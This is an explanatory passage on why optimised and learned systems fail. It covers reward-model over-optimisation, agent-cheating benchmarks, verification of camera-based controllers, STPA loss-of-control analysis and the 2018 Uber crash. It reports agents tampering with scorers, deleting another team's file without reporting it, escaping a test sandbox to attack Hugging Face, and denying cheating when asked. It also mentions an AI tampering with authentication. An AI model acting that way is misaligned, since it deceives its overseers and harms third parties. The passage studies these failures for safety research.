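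Both bounds, like similar ones for planners that merge several states into one, require a limit on the error at every state, so no search can find an error above that limit. Developers usually measure the average error on recorded data instead, which can be tiny even when the model is badly wrong about a few rare states. A planner that searches for high values may choose actions that lead to those states.

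### Agents that exploited a learned simulator

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported an example of this in *World Models* (2018). They built an agent for a video game in which the player has to survive monsters' fireballs for as long as possible. One network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, and a second learned to predict the next list from the current one and the player's move. A small controller then learned to play using only the second network's predictions in place of the real game.

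The controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. In some runs, its movements made fireballs vanish as they began to form. These movements don't have such effects in the real game. When the simulator's predictions had little randomness, the controller survived for nearly the maximum of 2,100 time steps in simulation but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player making random moves.

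The controller's inputs included the internal state of the network that simulated the game, which was part of the problem because it made the network's weak points easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the predictions more random, so that no trick worked reliably. With a good amount of randomness, the controller lasted about 920 steps in simulation and about 1,090 in the real game. With more, it did worse in both because the simulation had become too hard to learn from. They had to find the right amount by testing in the real game.

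### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers of language models face the same problem with a learned objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the language model (the policy) to produce responses that score highly. They expect real quality to rise with the score at first and then fall behind it, in line with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

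Measuring the fall with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

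They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own weights change. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the response has become. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, they found:

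best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n gain would peak at d = 2, or about 150 responses to choose from, and return to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

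Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell later and more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

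The optimiser's curse alone can't explain these curves. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, the share of any lead in the score that is real would be

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

That share is always positive, so more optimisation would always help a little. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The proxy's error then grows as the policy's responses become less like the training data, whereas independent noise would not grow in this way.

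The gold model and the proxies are networks of the same kind, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. The experiment therefore does not measure any difference between the gold score and what people want.

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, but they also lead to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve above also fits these methods when another language model, GPT-4, judges quality. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

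Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They treat the true worth of each response as a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and suppose that developers learn about it only through M comparisons. However they train the reward model, the gain over the original policy is then at most

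σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The formula closely resembles the one for the optimiser's curse, for a similar reason. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of n draws lies at most σ√(2 ln n) above average.

Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimisation can't add anything that the data support, but it can still do harm. So for best-of-n sampling, the number of responses worth comparing grows about in proportion to M. More data helps only slowly, because doubling √(ln M) requires raising M to its fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

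Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and ln M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root's advantage is clearer for the larger proxies, at least when the labels contain no noise. Growth in proportion to M or √M fits far worse than either. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a network in place of people.

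### Remedies and their weaknesses

One remedy is to make the estimates pessimistic by subtracting more from less certain scores. For the 100 routes with unequal errors, subtracting two standard errors takes 0.2 points from a well-tested route and 2 points from a poorly tested one, which removes most of the poorly tested routes' advantage. If all standard errors are equal, however, the ranking doesn't change. Pessimism works only if the designer knows which scores are unreliable, and a network can give wrong outputs with high confidence on inputs unlike its training data. Pessimism also keeps the robot away from excellent new routes. Banghua Zhu and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, proved that a pessimistic reward estimate can succeed where the best-fitting one fails, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough.

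Designers can also train several networks, called an ensemble, to score the same options. If the errors of four networks are independent, averaging their scores cuts the standard error from 1 to 0.5 and the overestimate for 100 routes from 2.5 points to 1.25. But networks that learn from the same ratings tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, adding more networks can't bring the overestimate below about 1.8 points. Disagreement among the networks can also serve as a measure of uncertainty, but it can't be used to detect an error they all share, such as overrating long answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it.

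Developers more often limit how far the policy may move. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no more than stopping training early. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with and without the penalty, although they warned that this could depend on their settings. They also noted that a very small but well-targeted change to the policy can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

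How badly optimising against a reward model can go wrong depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by a million points, and the reference policy produces that response once in a trillion times. A new policy that produces it once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 1,000 points without improving its other responses. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.02, about a tenth of that produced by choosing the better of two responses. If the errors followed a bell curve, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

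Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error has a light tail, meaning that extreme values are very rare, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high real utility. They also prove that when the tail is heavy, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they expect that future sources of reward could have heavy ones, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured could still occur with light tails if errors grow as responses become less familiar.

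Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the probability of each action separately. The system ranks the actions that a reference policy might take and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large. With q = 0.01, a response with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference policy would have at most a one-in-ten-billion chance. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q.

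This protection depends on how safe the reference policy is. If human drivers cause a serious accident on one delivery in a million, a quantiliser that imitates them with q = 0.01 could raise that to one in 10,000. The guarantee also weakens over a sequence of choices. If the system quantilises separately at each of ten steps, the factor of 100 can compound to 100^10, which makes the bound useless. Quantilising over complete plans avoids this but requires a reference policy for complete plans.

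Gao and colleagues also analysed what happens if developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times as the policy changes. If α and β stay constant, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of βd·ln k. The new comparisons reduce the errors on unfamiliar responses but not the loss from ordinary noise.

### Agents that cheat on tasks

In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to actively manipulate a score, and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for models that could. Newer agents do manipulate scores. An automatic scorer, such as a program that runs tests on the agent's code, errs upward when it gives full marks for work the agent hasn't done. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it reward hacking when reinforcement learning leads models to unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

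The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same test, and the table combines both sets of results.

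| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

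Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent's task was to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. The gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

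Models also cheat outside scenarios designed to tempt them. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

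Cheating also inflates the scores that developers use to judge what a model can do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files in the test system.

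The strictest instructions given to the models listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often under such instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system.

Repairing the scorer and its environment is more direct. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing the agents' success at the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were harder to find. An exploit rate such as 0.8% may therefore hold only for tasks about as hard as those tested.

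## Acting on and checking a simplified description

A planner with accurate scores can still go wrong because of what its map omits. The delivery robot's map omits ice as well as the café's tables, so a ramp at the end of a street is the same cell whether it is dry or icy. Treating different states as one is called abstraction. Engineers use it to make planning fast enough and to check systems too complicated to check in full detail, but a description that works well for planning may be useless for checking.

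### When merging states is harmless

Suppose the robot can take the ramp or a longer, level route. As before, it earns between 0 and 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, so no plan is worth more than 100 points.

| Ramp | Value of taking the ramp | Value of the level route |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 60 | 58 |
| Wet | 59.5 | 58 |
| Icy | 40 | 58 |

Merging the dry ramp with the wet one loses no points, because the robot should take the ramp in both cases, but merging the dry ramp with the icy one is dangerous, because the robot should avoid the ramp when it is icy. The planner computes the value of a merged cell as a weighted average of the states in it. If the ramp is icy on 5% of days, taking it is worth 59 points on average, so the planner sends the robot up the ramp every day. On icy days this loses 18 points.

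Averaged over all days, the loss is only 0.9 points per trip, which a test of average performance might not detect. But all of it occurs on the days when the robot may slide into the road.

### Bounds on the loss

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove limits on what merging can cost. Their simplest rule merges two states only if, for every action, the values of taking that action differ by at most ε. The value of an action here assumes that the robot acts optimally afterwards. If the robot follows the best policy for the merged map, its loss in the real world, from any starting state, is at most

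2ε/(1 − γ)²

Merging can introduce an error of up to ε at each future step, so the planner's estimate of an action's value can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ). The rest of the argument is much the same as for Singh and Yee's bound, and it introduces the factor of 2 and the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The bound is informative only when it is below 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value. With γ = 0.99, this requires ε to be less than 0.005. The dry and wet ramps differ by 0.5, a hundred times this limit, yet merging them is harmless. The bound depends on how far values differ, not on whether the difference changes the best action.

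To apply this rule exactly, designers need the optimal values, and anyone who has those has already solved the planning problem. A second rule avoids this by comparing what happens in the next step. It merges two states if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most ε and so do their probabilities of moving to each merged cell. With n original states, the loss is then at most

2ε(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)³

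For 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00000005, so in practice it covers only states that are almost identical.

Abel and colleagues also merged states by value in five small simulated tasks. In a task with randomly generated transitions, performance declined smoothly as ε increased. In Taxi, where an agent carries passengers across a grid, merging did not reduce performance until ε exceeded about 0.025, and then performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the task having a goal, because the agent receives no reward once the merged states omit a fact it needs to reach that goal. Similarly, a delivery map that merges two front doors may be adequate until the last metre, when the driver has to choose between them.

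### Why the past of a merged state matters

A merged cell, unlike a true state, often doesn't contain enough information to predict what happens next. Suppose the robot slips on half of its crossings when the ramp is icy and on 1% when it is dry. If the ramp is icy on 5% of days, the chance of a slip on the day's first crossing is 3.45%. If the robot does slip, the probability of ice rises to 72%, and the chance of a slip on the next crossing is 36.5%. The cell and the action are the same, but the risk is about ten times higher because the first slip is evidence of ice, which the map omits.

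Abel and colleagues define each original state as having a fixed weight within its cell, so the simplified model predicts a 3.45% risk even after five slips in a row. The right weights also depend on how the robot behaves. If dispatchers keep robots off the ramp on cold mornings, nearly all recorded crossings are dry, and a model fitted to them will underestimate the risk for a robot that goes out every day.

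Designers can fix this by adding the missing fact, for example with a thermometer, or by having the robot estimate the probability of ice from recent slips. Otherwise even a guard can't block the icy ramp without blocking the dry one too.

### Accurate on average or inclusive

Suppose the robot needs 0.8 metres to stop on average, but anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3 metres depending on its load and the surface. A model that always uses 0.8 metres is accurate on average. It predicts that the robot will never hit an obstacle if it brakes 1 metre away, but a heavily loaded robot can need 1.3 metres to stop and would hit it.

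A second model allows any stopping distance from 0.4 to 1.5 metres. It predicts an ordinary stop poorly, but it includes every real one. If the robot starts braking 1.6 metres from the obstacle, no stop in the model reaches it, so no real stop does either. This inference holds only if the model includes every real behaviour, so a safety proof needs such a model.

Inclusive models also produce false alarms. If the robot brakes 1.4 metres away, the second model includes a collision that could never happen. The range therefore has to be reasonably tight, as uncertainty sets do in robust control. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, records a concern that overestimating worst cases could make systems so cautious that they become less safe.

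### Simulation relations

Engineers can establish inclusion with a simulation relation, which pairs real states with abstract ones. With an error tolerance of ε, it must meet three conditions:

- Every real starting state has an abstract partner.
- Partners are never more than ε apart.
- Whenever the real system can move from x to x′, the abstract system can move from x's partner to a partner of x′.

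The third condition applies again after each step, so every real run has an abstract run that stays within ε of it. Therefore, if the abstract robot always stays within 12 − ε centimetres of the middle of the pavement, the real robot stays within 12 centimetres of it.

The steering rule from earlier, with b = 1 and k = 0.5, halves the deviation at each step. Suppose a bump then shifts the robot by up to 5 centimetres in either direction. The abstract robot follows the same rule and receives the same bumps, but rounds its deviation to the nearest multiple of 4 centimetres. If the real and abstract deviations are at most 4 centimetres apart, halving brings them within 2, and rounding adds at most 2. They therefore stay within 4 centimetres of each other, so ε is 4. Starting from the middle, the abstract robot can reach only −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. This means the real robot stays within 12 centimetres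 of the middle, though the exact limit is 10.

If the requirement is 11.5 centimetres, this proof fails even though the robot meets the requirement. Rounding to 1 centimetre reduces ε to 1 and gives a limit of 11, which is enough, but the abstract robot then has 21 reachable states instead of 5.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general procedure, in which engineers tighten the requirement to allow for the error, test the abstract system with a program called a model checker, and reduce ε if the test fails. The main obstacle is the number of abstract states. For example, halving the spacing for each of six state variables multiplies that number by 64.

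### Refinement driven by counterexamples

Making every cell smaller is often wasteful. Counterexample-guided refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, divides only the cells that cause a false alarm.

Suppose the robot's software keeps it off the ramp at 3 degrees or below, and ice never forms above that temperature. The abstract map omits temperature, so the model checker finds a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that ends in an unsafe state. Here, the robot enters the ramp, hits ice and slides into the road. Engineers replay these steps in a more detailed model that includes temperature and find that they can't happen, because the software would have kept the robot off the ramp. They then split the ramp's cell into a warm cell and a cold cell and rerun the checker, which now finds no way for the robot to end up in the road.

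If the detailed model also included meltwater that refreezes in the shade at 5 degrees, the replay would succeed, and the engineers would have found a real fault. If it omits meltwater too, they will wrongly dismiss the counterexample. The loop may also never end when the detailed model has infinitely many states.

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, applies refinement to a vehicle with a camera in a computer-generated scene. Its abstract object, an interval image, represents a set of images that the camera could take from a region. This works because the program that draws the scene determines every possible image, but nobody has such a program for a real street.

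### A camera network that steers an aeroplane

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aeroplane's distance from the line and the angle between them. A controller steers using both estimates, and the aeroplane's new position determines the next image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines how likely the aeroplane is to stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

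Because the camera and network were too complex to analyse, they replaced both with a table of error probabilities. They divided the aeroplane's position into five ranges and its heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers, and counted its outputs for each true state. For headings, the results were:

| True heading | TaxiNet output: left | TaxiNet output: straight | TaxiNet output: right |
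|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They combined this table and a similar one for position with simple models of the controller and the aeroplane. A model checker can then compute the probability of breaking either limit within a given number of steps.

In the combined model, successive perception errors can push the aeroplane past its heading limit. Suppose the aeroplane starts on the line, heading straight, and TaxiNet wrongly outputs "left". The controller turns it right, so it ends up to the right of the line and heading right. If TaxiNet again outputs "left", and also places the aeroplane on the line, the controller turns it right once more and it exceeds the limit. This sequence has a probability of 0.9%, which is nearly all of the roughly 1% risk that the first two steering actions break the limit.

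Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check on the network's internal activity, meant to reject images that the network was likely to get wrong. About 82% of images passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after too many failures it aborts. The risk over the first two actions drops to about 0.4% when it is calculated from the error probabilities for images that pass.

These probabilities are correct for the model, but they apply to a real aeroplane only if, as the study assumes, the images in use come from one unchanging distribution and the test images are independent samples from it. The model is also not inclusive. TaxiNet did not output "right" for any of the 2,101 images in which the aeroplane was heading left, so the model treats that mistake as impossible, but the data are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers computed confidence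 intervals for the overall risk, but only over a very short horizon because the calculation was slow, and they ignored errors that never occurred in the data.

The table leaves out facts that persist from one step to the next. If low sun causes TaxiNet to make an error on one image, it will probably cause an error on the next, but the model samples each error independently. With a single pooled table, the model also allows the light to change at random between images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly corrects this by building separate tables for bright and dark conditions.

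Other studies of the same task avoid averages. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes the starting states from which the aeroplane ends up off the runway. The network caused failures that perfect vision would not have, mainly near the runway's edges. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes the network could output anything and derives which sequences of outputs would keep the aeroplane safe. The result is a requirement, and developers still have to check whether the network meets it.

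### Perception contracts

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, used sets of errors instead of probabilities. They studied a simulated lane-following electric car and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. For each small region of states, they built a set of acceptable network outputs. They found its centre by regression on labelled images, then used an optimisation program to find the largest radius at which the vehicle would still meet its safety requirement.

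They proved that the vehicle meets the requirement whenever the network's outputs lie in these sets. They measured how often the outputs do lie there, rather than proving it, because that depends on light, road surface and everything else that affects an image. They used at least 300 simulated images per region, which gives 90% confidence that the true share of outputs inside the set is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share.

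For the car, the measured share exceeded 90% in several regions. The car's controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so at 90% about one output a second would still fall outside the set. The proof doesn't cover such an output, though the output isn't necessarily dangerous. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as the probability that the whole system is safe.

The share was lowest when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, which is the safest state. The car's deviation was required never to grow, which leaves no room for error when the deviation is zero. Requiring only that the deviation stay below a fixed limit removed the problem in the middle, while low shares remained in the states where the car really was in danger.

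*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML Enabled Systems* (2023) develops a general theory of this idea and algorithms that learn the sets from images. A perception contract describes the errors in a network's estimates that the rest of the system can tolerate. It refers to the true state of the world, such as the car's actual distance from the middle of the lane, unlike an ordinary contract between software components. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that tools for verifying networks therefore can't prove that a network satisfies the contract, because they relate a network's outputs only to its input pixels.

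Engineers can also use a contract to find the conditions in which a system is safe to use. They start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until the network meets the contract and the contract guarantees safety. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers have used this method to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing. A pilot can check the sun's angle before handing over control, but can't check the contract during the landing, because that would require knowing the aeroplane's true position, which the camera network is meant to estimate.

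### Checking the model in a new place

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out that perception contracts and similar models have no guarantee when the images differ from those used to build them. Their method first replaces each error probability with a range. For example, TaxiNet output "left" for 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aeroplane was heading right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9.3% to 12.1% for the probability of that error. A model checker then finds the highest risk that any combination of values in the ranges allows.

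To use the system somewhere new, engineers record runs there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. The resulting guarantee has two probabilities, for instance a 95% probability that the system is safe on at least 99% of its runs. If the new place is very different, the first probability falls, so engineers can see that the old proof may not apply.

In simulations of a path-following task and of a car that must climb out of a valley, the method reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones. However, the recordings must include the true state at each moment as well as the network's estimate. A simulator provides the true state automatically, but on a real street or runway somebody has to measure it.

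## Why sound parts can make an unsafe whole

Engineers can check the delivery robot's camera network, its map and its brakes one by one and find that each works well enough. The robot may still be unsafe, because small failure rates add up over a long task and parts that each work as intended can interact in unsafe ways.

### How small failure rates add up

A delivery might take 20 steps, such as reading the address, crossing a road and unlocking the lid. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all 20 steps succeed in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of deliveries. A task of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds about 37% of the time. In general, n steps that each have a small failure probability ε all succeed with probability of about e^(−nε), so a task ten times as long needs steps that fail a tenth as often to succeed at the same rate.

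This calculation assumes that the robot never corrects a failed step. If it notices each failure and tries the step once more, the step fails only when both attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, that happens 0.25% of the time, and the robot completes 95% of its deliveries instead of 36%. Retrying helps less when the attempts aren't independent. For example, a camera that can't read a worn house number will probably fail to read it the second time too.

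Real failures often share a cause. Suppose every step fails in heavy rain, which falls on 5% of days, and no step fails otherwise. Each step is still 95% reliable, but now all 20 succeed on 95% of days. The shared cause makes the chain more reliable than the first calculation suggests, but retrying a failed step won't help while the rain lasts. Shared causes also make backups less useful. Two detectors that each miss 5% of pedestrians will both miss 0.25% of them if their errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same people. A designer who overlooks shared causes will therefore be too pessimistic about a chain of steps and too optimistic about backups. Knowing only that each step is 95% reliable, a designer can't tell whether all 20 succeed 95% of the time or never, as would happen if a different step failed each day.

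### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

This arithmetic assumes that a failed step doesn't make later steps less reliable. That is often untrue of a robot that learned to steer by imitation, where a network is trained to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Expert operators keep the robot near the middle of the pavement, so the recordings contain few images taken from the kerb. One steering mistake can take the robot to the kerb, where the network makes more mistakes because it has had few examples to copy.

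Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each of the T steps in a task costs between 0 and 1. The network's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks reach this limit. Because ε is an average over the whole task, all the mistakes may fall on the first step, which then has a probability Tε of going wrong. If a mistake there spoils all T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is Tε × T.

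With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, 10% of runs would go wrong at the first step and lose all 100 steps, for an average loss of 10 steps per run. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average loss would be 0.1 steps. Doubling the length of the task raises the first average to 40 and the second to 0.2. In a less extreme case, where the robot is equally likely to leave familiar states at every step and never returns, the average loss is 4.9 steps in 100 and 18.8 in 200, so it still almost quadruples when the task doubles.

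Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a component receives its own last output as input. A robot's software might work out which side of the street the robot is on from its previous answer and whether the robot has just crossed. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time when its previous answer was correct. After one error, its answers stay wrong until another error cancels the first. Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of about 29 wrong answers in 100 steps.

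The loss need not grow with the square of T if the robot can recover. Let u be the largest loss that a single mistake can cause when an expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the rate of mistakes in the states that the network itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is then at most uTε. If a mistake never sets the robot back more than five steps, a run of 100 steps with ε = 0.1% loses at most 0.5 steps on average. But if the robot tips over the kerb and can't get up, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

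Recordings of experts can't supply this second kind of ε, because they don't show the states that the network reaches. The same paper proposes a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which the network drives, the expert says what they would have done in each state it visited, and the network is retrained on all the answers so far. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a car-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, and it did better than earlier methods. Mistakes in a game do no harm, but a real robot has to make them somewhere safe or with someone ready to take over.

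### Accidents as failures of control

In the cases discussed so far, something has always gone wrong in a component. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) that also covers cases where every component works as it should. In STAMP, a system is safe while it stays within its safety constraints, and an accident means that whoever or whatever should have enforced those constraints failed to do so.

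*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory and applies it to AI. It calls the plant the controlled process. The controller uses a control algorithm to choose its control actions. The algorithm relies on a process model, which is the controller's picture of how the process works and what state it is in. A human controller's process model is that person's understanding of the process, and it can go out of date like any other model.

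Leveson's method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Applied to the delivery robot, they might go as follows. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured pedestrian, and the hazardous states that can lead to them, such as moving too fast to stop before reaching someone. Next they draw the control structure, which here includes a remote operator who watches video and can stop the robot. Then they go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. For the operator's stop command there are four possibilities:

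- The operator doesn't send it when someone steps out.
- The operator sends it while the robot is on a road crossing, and the robot stops in front of a car.
- The operator sends it too late.
- The operator releases the robot too soon, before the person has passed.

Finally, the engineers look for why each of these might happen. The operator might stop the robot too late because the video arrives two seconds late. The camera, the network connection and the operator could all meet their specifications, and the operator's process model would still be two seconds old.

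Barrett and colleagues, from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, used this scheme to classify the ways people can lose control of a system containing AI. They listed AI-related causes at each point in a control loop with a human controller. The process model can be wrong because the AI is more or less capable than tests showed, or because it meets situations unlike its training data and nobody notices. The control algorithm can be too slow if the AI acts faster than its supervisors. An organisation may know that it should switch a system off but be unwilling to because its business depends on the system. It may also relax its precautions after a period when only luck prevented accidents. At the actuator, an AI pursuing goals of its own might tamper with authentication so that the controller's commands are treated as an impostor's.

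Most of these worries are familiar from AI safety research. The scheme locates each one, which helps an engineer decide where to put a check. For instance, a remedy for slow supervisors won't fix authentication problems.

The study has narrow limits, which its authors state. They analysed one simple loop during operation, and left out design and development, automated controllers, layers of management and regulation, and interactions between several AI agents. They did not compare STPA with other methods, and they don't claim that it finds every hazard. They demonstrated the scheme on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to flag bomb threats in chats, and found it straightforward to apply. But an imaginary case can't show whether the scheme would have caught a hazard that practising engineers missed. STPA also gives no probabilities, so engineers need other evidence to decide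 which of the listed hazards matter most.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

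The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software predicted an object's path from its class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other"), a typical goal for that class, and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated any object classed as "other" as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
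|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

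Someone walking across a road seems to stand still if the software keeps only her latest position. When the software kept the same classification of her long enough to build up a history of her positions, it combined that history with the typical goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, which is to travel along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

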